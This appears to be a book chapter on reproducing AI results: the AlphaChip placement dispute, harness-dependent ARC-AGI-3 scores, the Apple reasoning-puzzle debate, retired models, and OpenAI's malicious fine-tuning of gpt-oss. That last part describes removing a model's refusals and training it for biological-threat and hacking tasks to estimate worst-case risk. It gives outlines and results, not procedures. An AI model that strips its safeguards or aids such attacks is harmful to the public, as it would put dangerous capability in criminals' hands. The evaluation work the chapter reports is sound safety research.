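Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) drew on the San Diego work and an unpublished study by other Google employees, and concluded that errors had substantially undermined the integrity of the original paper. Several of his complaints concern missing information. The original paper gave results for five blocks out of many, omitted the number and sizes of their macros, and did not describe how skilled the human designers were or how hard they had tried. Markov also criticizes the method's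 coarse grid, which spreads small macros apart and lengthens the wires between them. On one IBM circuit, the Google employees' study found a wirelength of 44.1 for reinforcement learning and 27.5 for RePlAce. He is less fair in objecting that the original team used annealing to polish layouts without measuring its effect, since the team reported that this step shortened wires by an average of 1.07% in production.

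Markov also cited fraud allegations that a dismissed Google engineer made in a lawsuit. The authors deny the allegations and say the engineer told a Google investigator that he had no evidence for his suspicion. Outsiders' failure to match a result is poor evidence of fraud, because a missing setting would have the same effect.

Both sides had something at stake. Google's authors were defending their own paper, in which they claimed to beat RePlAce, and Kahng was RePlAce's senior author. According to the Google authors, Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and had co-written the unpublished study without disclosing it in his article. They also say a Google review committee found that the study's experiments did not support its conclusions.

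### The authors' objections

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, made four main objections to the San Diego test. The San Diego team then repeated its work with those objections in mind. The resulting paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, passed peer review at an engineering journal in December 2025. In an appendix table, the team lists ten criticisms and marks the "remaining gap" for each as "None", which is a slightly generous assessment of its own work.

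Goldie and colleagues objected that the 2023 test had skipped pre-training, which they compared to judging AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, by a version that had never seen a game of Go. The San Diego team answered that Circuit Training had come without pre-training scripts. Circuit Training's documentation had also reported that training from scratch on Ariane gave results "comparable or better" than the fine-tuned ones in Google's paper. Goldie and colleagues replied that pre-training just means running the code on several examples, which the code had always allowed.

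Google's researchers were right that the 2023 test left out pre-training, a central part of their method. But nobody outside Google could have run the version in the paper, because the 20 training blocks were secret and Google did not release pre-trained weights until August 2024. Cheng and colleagues then tested those weights and found that pre-training helped. It cut the wiring by 31% on a large processor design called BlackParrot, and on a block with 532 macros the network learned to produce usable layouts only with pre-training. Even so, the method still performed worse than the alternatives, as the BlackParrot results in 45-nanometre technology show.

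| Method | Wire after routing (metres) | Total delay (nanoseconds) | Proxy cost | Run time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's method, from scratch | 47.8 | 1,203 | 1.057 | 56.8 |
| Google's method, pre-trained | 33.2 | 1,487 | 0.970 | 64.0 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 3,013 | 0.878 | 11.2 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | 868 | 1.151 | 0.3 |
| Cadence's tool | 23.1 | 356 | 1.024 | 0.3 |
| Human designers | 25.9 | 322 | 1.263 | under 12 |

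Goldie and colleagues object that the 2023 test used too little computing power. It used 26 programs to collect training examples, where the original paper had used 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16. These figures are correct, but the complaint about GPUs is weak. Goldie and colleagues support it with a graph from a follow-up paper by Google researchers, but the graph goes no higher than 8 GPUs, and that paper recommended a configuration that 8 GPUs can run. According to the San Diego team, the same paper shows that using more collection programs speeds up training without improving the final layout.

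For the new test, the team raised the number of collectors to 256 and ran Ariane in 7-nanometre technology, the one block for which Google had published a result. Google had reported a proxy cost of 0.787. The team got 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with the pre-trained weights, both slightly better than Google's figure. This is good evidence that the new set-up gave the method enough computing resources, at least for a block of that size. Annealing did better still, with a cost of 0.750.

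**Training stopped early.** Goldie and colleagues examined the training curves that the team had posted for four of its six test cases. In two, the network was still improving when training ended, and in the other two the curve had jumped upwards partway through. This was a fair criticism of the 2023 results. In the new test, the team generally doubled the number of training rounds from the 200 that Google's documentation suggested to 400, and repeated runs that failed. It also found that one run could learn while another with the same machine, netlist and random seed did not. The team still cut some training short, abandoning training from scratch on the 532-macro block after three attempts of 200 rounds each. But the pre-trained version ran for 189 hours on that block and still scored slightly worse than ten hours of annealing, so stopping early no longer explains the overall result.

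**Unrepresentative chips.** The 2023 designs used 45- and 12-nanometre technology, while Google's blocks were below 7 nanometres, where wires become congested at lower densities. Goldie and colleagues suggested that the scoring function might need different weights for older technologies. They also complained that the 2023 team had not supplied the netlists behind its main results despite more than ten requests. The team has since published its code and data, and outside researchers have replicated its annealing results. The team also converted Google's 7-nanometre Ariane block to a standard format, made versions two and four times as large, and moved its other designs to an academic 7-nanometre kit. These further tests did not change its conclusions.

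This objection still has some force, because an academic kit is not equivalent to a factory process, nor an open processor to a TPU. Yet the same authors wrote that others were free to evaluate the method "on any public benchmark" and acknowledged that no open benchmarks exist for the most advanced processes, so critics cannot be faulted for using the only chips available.

Google's authors had stronger evidence on a smaller point, that their method did not depend on a commercial tool. Their original procedure used rough component positions from such a tool when it formed the clusters. The San Diego team reported in 2023 that using these positions shortened wires by up to 10%, which suggested that the tool accounted for some of the method's success. Goldie and colleagues removed the positions on one TPU block and saw no loss of quality. In a new test, also on one block, the San Diego team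 found no benefit from them either.

Goldie and colleagues also objected to the comparison with Cadence's tool, because the version tested was newer than their method. The San Diego team therefore ran the 2019, 2020 and 2021 versions on Ariane. Even the 2019 version produced a layout with 13% less wire than Google's pre-trained network did. Goldie and colleagues had run their own blind comparison in 2020, in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced them. Their method beat one commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. They could not name the tools, because the vendors' licences forbid public comparisons. Cadence has since relaxed its policy enough for the San Diego team to publish the scripts it used.

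### What the new results establish

By the San Diego team's count, annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of nine test cases, ahead of Google's method. But a good proxy cost does not guarantee a good chip. On BlackParrot, annealing had the best proxy cost and the worst delay, and the human designers had the reverse. Across 30 layouts of Ariane, the rank correlation between proxy cost and total delay was only 0.09, where 1 would mean the two measures ranked the layouts identically and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. The layout with the better proxy cost therefore had the smaller delay in only about 55% of pairs. The team considered only layouts with fairly good proxy costs, which tends to weaken a correlation. Goldie and colleagues had criticised the 2023 study for a similar choice.

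A weak proxy is a problem both for Google's method, which optimises it, and for anyone who cites annealing's proxy cost as proof of better chips. In fact, the pre-trained method had less total delay than annealing in six of the nine cases. The comparisons with human designers and commercial software are more damaging to Google's method because they are based on the finished layout. Cadence's tool had the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases, and human designers did better than the pre-trained method in five of the six cases with large designs.

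None of this shows that the 2021 results on TPU blocks were wrong. The San Diego team replicated the test on other chips and never had the TPU blocks needed to reproduce the original table. Goldie and colleagues say that another Google team reproduced the paper's results before releasing the code, but that team could use Google's private data. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by anyone else.

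In September 2023 *Nature* attached a note to the paper warning readers that others had questioned its performance claims, and the researcher who had written a favourable commentary in the journal retracted it. According to Goldie and colleagues, the journal's investigation and a second peer review ended in April 2024, when an editor wrote to them that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 the journal removed the note and published an addendum by the authors. Google DeepMind announced the addendum in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, which also released the pre-trained weights and named the method AlphaChip. Markov responded that the addendum addressed none of the major concerns, Data Center Dynamics reported. He added that without the training data, outsiders could not check whether the network had already been trained on a test block. *Nature*'s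 editors saw no need to correct or retract the paper, but their decision does not establish which program an engineer should use.

Google's own use of the method is better evidence that it works. Goldie and colleagues count 10, 15 and 25 of its layouts in three successive generations of TPU, and the chipmaker MediaTek has said it extended the method for its own chips. A company would be unlikely to put bad layouts into its most important hardware to protect a paper. These figures show that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but they don't show that annealing or a commercial tool would have done worse. Researchers still treat the method as a starting point. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first to treat macro placement as a reinforcement learning problem, but criticises it for needing too many examples to learn.

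### What authors must publish if they insist on their own configuration

Authors may reasonably insist that a fair test of their method follows their instructions. That gives them a duty to make the instructions possible to follow. In the chip dispute, outsiders would have needed:

- the source code for every step, including the scoring function and the rival methods in the comparison
- the exact version, settings and computing budget, with a rule for when to stop training
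- the pre-trained weights, or else the training data and the scripts to recreate them
- at least one public test case with the expected result and its normal variation between runs

The last item takes little work and can settle much of a dispute. Google's published score for the 7-nanometre Ariane block let the San Diego team show that it was running the code properly, whatever else it had changed. Timing also matters, because Google released its pre-trained weights more than three years after the paper, and until then no critic could fully answer the objection that they had not pre-trained. Researchers who publish results on commercial language models may be unable to meet this duty, because the company can change or withdraw the model.

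Google had faced a similar dispute over medical research. In January 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported in *Nature* that their AI system for reading mammograms outperformed radiologists in some settings. They did not release the code, saying it depended too heavily on Google's internal tools, but maintained that their written description was enough for others to repeat the work. In *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) checked that description. The system combined three networks, and they looked for six basic training settings for each, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. Of the 16 settings that applied across the three networks, eight were missing and one was unclear, so nobody could have rebuilt the system from the text alone.

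McKinney and colleagues supplied the missing settings in an addendum. They pointed out that researchers could apply for access to their larger dataset, and that the other belonged to an American hospital system, so they could not share it. They said that most of the remaining code managed Google's own computers and would be of little use elsewhere. They also refused to release the trained model, saying that regulators might class it as a medical device, that people could misuse it, and that its weights might reveal information about the patients whose scans had trained it. They added that medical technology had to remain commercially sustainable.

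The risks to patients are a good reason not to put the model on the internet, but they do not apply to the training code. Haibe-Kains and colleagues had anticipated the problem of internal tools and suggested releasing the code anyway, with a small artificial dataset to show how it worked. If the scans had to stay private, the authors could publish the model's prediction and the correct answer for each case, so others could at least check the statistics. If even that was impossible, they could let a few trained independent investigators see the data and verify the analysis.

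Chip designers could adapt the last suggestion. Google may have good commercial reasons to keep its TPU blocks secret, but it could let an outside engineer run annealing and a current commercial tool on them under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the relative scores, if the vendors' licences allowed it. It could also run AlphaChip itself, in the configuration it considers correct, on the public designs the San Diego team released. Madden made much the same proposal in 2024. When Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results that year, they did not provide any.

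## Language-model scores that depend on who sets up the test

In November 2026 OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of puzzle games, under one set-up and 70.3% under another. The difference comes from the software around the model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the two scores side by side. ARC Prize, which built the test, allows both set-ups and labels them, whereas in the chip dispute nobody outside Google could run the method exactly as its authors had.

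### The two set-ups for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into simple grid games whose rules and goals it must work out by experiment. The model receives a text version of the screen, chooses an action, and receives the next screen. ARC Prize first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. A model's score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with the people who finished the same level.

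A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the scaffold has to send it any information it needs about earlier moves. ARC Prize calls its scaffolds harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's account of its tests on the previous version of the model in September 2026, explains the two that ARC Prize uses. Models like Astra write out private reasoning before they answer. Under the Standard harness, the model loses that reasoning by the next move and keeps only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for long tasks. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning between moves and uses "compaction", which condenses a conversation that has grown too long.

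| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic leads in one column and OpenAI in the other. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which lists scores from both harnesses together without labels. That figure is presumably an adapter score, since Faisal gives 81.2% for the standard set-up.

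ARC Prize began to report both scores after OpenAI complained. In July an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%. OpenAI blamed two features of the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games with reasoning retained and compaction switched on. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

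ARC Prize replied that it used a standardised approach without provider-specific settings to make comparisons fair, according to the technology news site The Decoder. If every company brought its own software, the scores would reflect the software as well as the models. ARC Prize also believes that a future system with general human abilities should be able to solve the games using only its own notes.

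OpenAI has the better argument about ordinary use, because ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex both retain reasoning. It also has a fair point about the comparison with people, who don't forget their plans after every move. But an identical interface can still suit some models better than others. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, a set of test results, notes that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the rest, did not think aloud in their replies. They returned only a command such as "ACTION1", so they had no reasoning to consult later. ARC Prize therefore changed its instructions to the models.

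The 70.3% measures how well GPT-6.2 Astra plays when it has to rely on its own notes, and the 100% how well it plays with the memory OpenAI designed for it. Neither is a score for the model alone. But the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far. With the same kind of memory, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games. Under the Standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September, so most of the improvement on that harness must have come from the model. Comparing 7.8% with 99.9% is misleading because it mixes the two set-ups.

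The Standard harness is also worth keeping for a practical reason. Several models now score above 97% with an adapter, so those scores are barely useful for ranking them, while scores on the Standard harness still range from about 50% to 81%.

### How settings, tools and repeated attempts move a score

Users of most commercial models can choose how much the model reasons before answering. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning levels in both harnesses and published the cost of each run.

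| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Changing the reasoning setting moves the standard score by 45 points and the adapter score by about three. A tester who had varied the setting in only one harness would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its effect in the other. Runs with more reasoning also tended to cost less, perhaps because a model that plans well needs fewer moves. The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are each the best of six runs, so they slightly overstate the model's performance. The adapter scored best at "high" rather than "max", but the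 gap is small enough that it may be due to chance.

A model's score can depend heavily on how much computing the tester allows. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on the first ARC-AGI test. The model scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

Tools can make up for a weaker model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, using an open-source model on a single graphics processor with no internet connection. The system's scaffold lets the model test a guess about a game's rules with a few actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files it can read later. Frieder credits many design and training choices for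 the score, rather than any single one. The competition uses different games from those in the tables above, so its scores are not directly comparable.

ARC Prize saw something similar when it let GPT-6 Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find paths, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

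The number of attempts is the easiest of these factors to calculate. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that succeeds 70% of the time on one try will succeed at least once in two tries 91% of the time, in three tries 97.3%, and in four tries

1 − 0.3⁴ = 1 − 0.0081 = 99.2%.

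Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reports the same score for GPT-6 Astra "within four attempts" on a test of taking apart compiled programs. A single-try success rate of 70% would be enough to produce it, though the true rate may well be higher. The formula also assumes that failures are random. If a model always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest, it will score 70% however many tries it gets. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the tester publishes the single-try score or the results for each task.

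Whether it is fair to score a model on four attempts depends on who gets to choose among the answers. An attacker who can check immediately whether a break-in worked needs only one success. A customer who asks once gets a correct answer 70% of the time. A firm that needs four jobs in a row done correctly will get them only 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

### Best-case performance and ordinary use

The AAIMES Network, the group of government testing bodies, wants evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they start. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute of what the members agreed, distinguishes best-case performance from performance in expected real-world use. Which one to measure depends on the purpose of the test. Evaluators need elicitation to measure the best case, but to measure ordinary use they need the scaffold,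 and the balance between cost and performance, that real users would choose.

A government testing whether a model could help a criminal break into a power company should give the model good tools, many attempts and no filters, and perhaps fine-tune it. A capable criminal would do as much of this as possible, so a weak set-up would understate the danger. A hospital choosing an assistant for its nurses should instead test the product as sold, with the nurses' own questions and one answer to each, because an elaborate set-up would overstate how useful the assistant will be on the ward.

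The network finished its first best-practice document in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the document tells evaluators how to define their objective, keep settings and scoring comparable, improve elicitation in rounds, and keep logs. In a companion piece, France's evaluation institute recommends first identifying the decision the result will inform and what result would change it, then starting with light tests. The members have not settled how to test a whole system, including its harness, as opposed to a model alone.

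Developers' announcements often mix results from set-ups close to their products with results from set-ups that differ from what users get. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, from a set-up close to OpenAI's products. But OpenAI ran some of its cybersecurity tests of the same model without the safeguards that users get.

Even a test with the product's own memory can differ greatly from ordinary use. The 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. The games also come without instructions, so they don't test whether a model does what someone asked. Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted, and that most user feedback was negative.

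### Apple's puzzles and the replies

A set-up can also make a model look worse than it is. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. The models included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3-mini and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. All are long out of date, but the argument over the test is still useful.

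One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list.

On easy puzzles, models that reasoned at length did no better than models that answered directly. They did better on harder puzzles, but both kinds failed completely beyond a certain puzzle size. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to reason less, although they had plenty of their token budget left. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt did not help much. The Apple team took this as evidence of a basic limit in how the models reasoned.

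Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Anthropic's Claude Opus and later said began as a joke. He argued that the models had reached the limit on how much they could write. Some had stopped on purpose, writing that the full list of moves would be too long. When he asked instead for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, the models he tried wrote one.

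The output limit was about 64,000 tokens, and each move takes roughly ten. A list of moves would therefore need about 41,000 tokens for 12 discs, which fits, and about 82,000 for 13, which doesn't. The reasoning uses part of the same allowance, so the practical limit was somewhat lower. (Lawsen's reply put the limit at seven or eight discs, based on the wrong assumption that the output grows with the square of the number of moves.) The limit explains why no model could have passed the largest puzzles, but not why the models were already failing at around eight to ten discs, where the list takes 10,000 tokens at most.

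Lawsen also objected, correctly, that the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. In the puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, this is impossible. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

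Varela and colleagues tested both objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of length, but the models still had trouble at around eight discs. On River Crossing puzzles that had solutions, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because a boat that holds four can carry any number of pairs across by repeating a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one comes back.

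Small errors that accumulate can also cause a sudden collapse. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete seven discs (127 moves) in 28% of attempts, eight discs (255 moves) in 8%, and ten discs almost never. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues built a scaffold to avoid this problem. They gave the model the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. Their system completed 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

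The Apple team's result was true of those models when they worked without tools and wrote out the whole solution in one response. That was a legitimate test, and people did use chatbots that way. But the team presented the result as a limit on reasoning, and a different scaffold removed the limit.

### Why tests of commercial models are hard to repeat

Anthropic has retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so nobody outside the company can rerun the Claude part of Apple's experiment, though anyone can still rerun the part that used DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public.

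A company may change a model before retiring it. In *How is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. This change was trivial, but it would have broken any software that ran the answers directly. The researchers could trace it only because OpenAI still offered both dated versions.

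More recent results show the same thing on a smaller scale. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series, in September 2026, and a version marked 1017 at 78.1% in October. Readers of a paper that named only "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash" would not know which score to expect. The o3 result was harder still to check, because OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released to the public in April 2025 was not the version that had scored 75.7%. The released model got 53% at its medium setting.

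Testers cannot see everything that shapes a model's answers. A company can change a filter or its hidden instructions without changing the model's name. ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that its adapter preserves for Astra, so part of the configuration behind the 100% score is visible only to OpenAI. Most of the games are also secret, to stop developers from training on them, so outsiders can replicate the result only on the public games. ARC Prize also left out one score for Claude Opus 4.8 because the connection kept timing out at the highest reasoning setting.

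Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. In 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines, an American AI company, sent one prompt 1,000 times to an open-weight model and got 80 different answers, even with the temperature at zero, which should remove all randomness. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the computer adds numbers. This slightly changes the rounding errors, which occasionally changes which word the model picks. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. Customers of a closed model can't change its calculations, so they have to run each test several times and report the spread.

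The best-known case of a developer withdrawing a model is Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code (the company later reused the name for other products). In March 2023 OpenAI told users that it would shut off access in about three days. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor counted around 100 academic papers that had relied on the model. Without access to it, nobody could have reproduced those results, and researchers in the middle of a project would have had to start again with another model. After protests, OpenAI agreed to keep Codex available through its programme for researchers.

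Developers have since made this easier to plan for. They sell many models in dated versions, such as the "GPT-5.6 Luna 2026-07-30" in ARC Prize's table, so a tester can "pin" one version instead of being moved to the next. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of retirement dates, and as of 2025 Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Both companies have also given approved researchers free credits to run tests.

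Sixty days is enough to finish an experiment, but peer review often takes longer, so a model can become unavailable before the paper about it is published. Free credits do not help once the model is gone. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That makes later reproduction possible in principle, but the company did not promise to let outsiders run the old models. Researchers who want others to be able to check a result years later are safer testing an open-weight model, or at least including one alongside the commercial models, and saving every prompt, setting and answer.

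## Changing a model's weights to test it: OpenAI's gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Researchers can repeat tests on such models because the weights remain available, but this also meant that OpenAI could not take the models back if someone trained them to help with a crime. Before the release, OpenAI therefore trained the larger model in the way it feared an attacker would, and measured the result.

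### Why evaluators alter a model

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the paper on OpenAI's experiment, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that such figures describe only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. A company that runs a closed model can add a filter, fix a weakness or ban an account, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without filters and train it to stop refusing. People already publish "uncensored" versions of popular open-weight models. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary in West Point's counter-terrorism journal, discusses how terrorists might misuse them.

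The developer's specified use is therefore a poor guide to how an open-weight model could be misused. An evaluator needs to know what the model can do after as much modification as an attacker could carry out. In one of OpenAI's tests, a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored above the experts' score of 20%.

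### What OpenAI trained for and what it found

Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. They applied it to biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas of severe risk that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because they judged the model too far from a dangerous level. The framework's important threshold is "High", which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

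The imagined attacker had technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is large relative to the original training run, which took 2.1 million processor-hours according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the run would cost $4.2 million.

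OpenAI first trained the model until it rarely refused unsafe requests, and found that this did not reduce its general ability. It then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles. It published only an outline of the procedure and kept the altered weights private.

OpenAI compared the altered models with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The comparison with the open-weight models showed how much the release would add to what criminals could already download. The table gives the biology results.

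| Biology test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Altered gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | 20% | higher | lower |
| ProtocolQA (mistakes in published laboratory procedures) | 54% | lower | lower |
| TroubleshootingBench (mistakes in unpublished procedures) | 36.4% | lower | lower |
| Knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80% | lower | one point higher |

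The expert scores were calculated in different ways. The 80%, for example, comes from taking a group of experts' most common answer to each question, and most individual experts scored lower. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, but on most tests at least one other came close. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four of its own tests on the altered model, which on average scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1.

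Further training helped much less with hacking. On professional-level puzzles the altered model's small improvement was within the margin of error, and o3 still did better. No model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without help. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. It mostly failed through a lack of general competence, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching a private copy of software for flaws could make that many attempts, but one attacking a live network would risk being noticed.

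OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered models had not reached High in either area, and the company released the weights. Wallace and colleagues describe the added risk as small and the measurements as noisy. They also warn against judging each release only by the risk it adds, because small increases could together bring open-weight models to a dangerous level without any single release being responsible. Open-weight models have since become considerably more capable. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. This exercise was not one of OpenAI's five, so the result is only roughly comparable with OpenAI's.

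### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to METR (2025), OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned better elicitation or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 working days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the weights. It first supplied a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an altered version of a different model, o4-mini. The reviewers also had a one-hour session with OpenAI's researchers.

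METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It asked OpenAI to:

- check that ProtocolQA was a sound test
- train the model on material closer to that test
- show how scores change with more computing
- state what resources it assumed an attacker would have
- separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by inability
- give clear criteria for classifying a model as High

ProtocolQA mattered because o3 had already beaten the experts on OpenAI's other three established biology tests. If ProtocolQA was faulty, OpenAI had little other evidence that o3, or any weaker model, fell short of expert level. An earlier version of the test had overstated performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. OpenAI also added training data on laboratory mistakes and created TroubleshootingBench as a further check.

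According to METR, OpenAI carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and part of the sixth. It still has not published its criteria for High. It told METR that it decides by "a holistic process", and later that it had set thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. This is a serious gap because readers can see that the altered gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the level at which OpenAI would have held back the weights.

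The tallies of what OpenAI adopted differ slightly. METR reports that OpenAI claimed nine of the 17, while METR's own table adds up to eight. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, of which it acted on 11, including nine of 12 urgent ones. It declined the other three urgent ones, which presumably came from SecureBio or Kang:

- It would not use a stronger scaffold, which picks the best of several attempts, on every test, because it expected little gain.
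- It would not drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, because no other test gave the same information.
- It would not calculate how well someone could do by using a closed model and turning to an open one whenever the closed one refused, because closed models rarely refused the harmless substitute questions that made up most of the tests.

OpenAI had some evidence for the first decision, though it looks odd in a study of the worst case. None of the extra methods OpenAI tried on the hacking puzzles, including a scaffold of this kind, had raised scores by more than four points.

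This kind of review can find a missing test or an unrealistic assumption, but it cannot establish that the training worked as well as it should have, because the reviewers must trust the reported results and cannot test their own ideas. The San Diego team had to run the code to find out how erratic the training of Google's chip-design method was. SecureBio was in a stronger position than METR because it put its own questions to the altered model. But OpenAI had made that model, so SecureBio could not tell whether better training would have made it more dangerous.

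OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defends the choice of a review by saying that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and skill for such an experiment. That is a fair reason not to expect METR to repeat the whole study, but a weaker one for giving outsiders no control over the training, since OpenAI could have let an outsider direct a run on OpenAI's computers. The review did have one advantage over a later independent experiment, because it came early enough to improve the original.

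METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft. METR says its conclusions did not change.

### Testing open-weight models without permission

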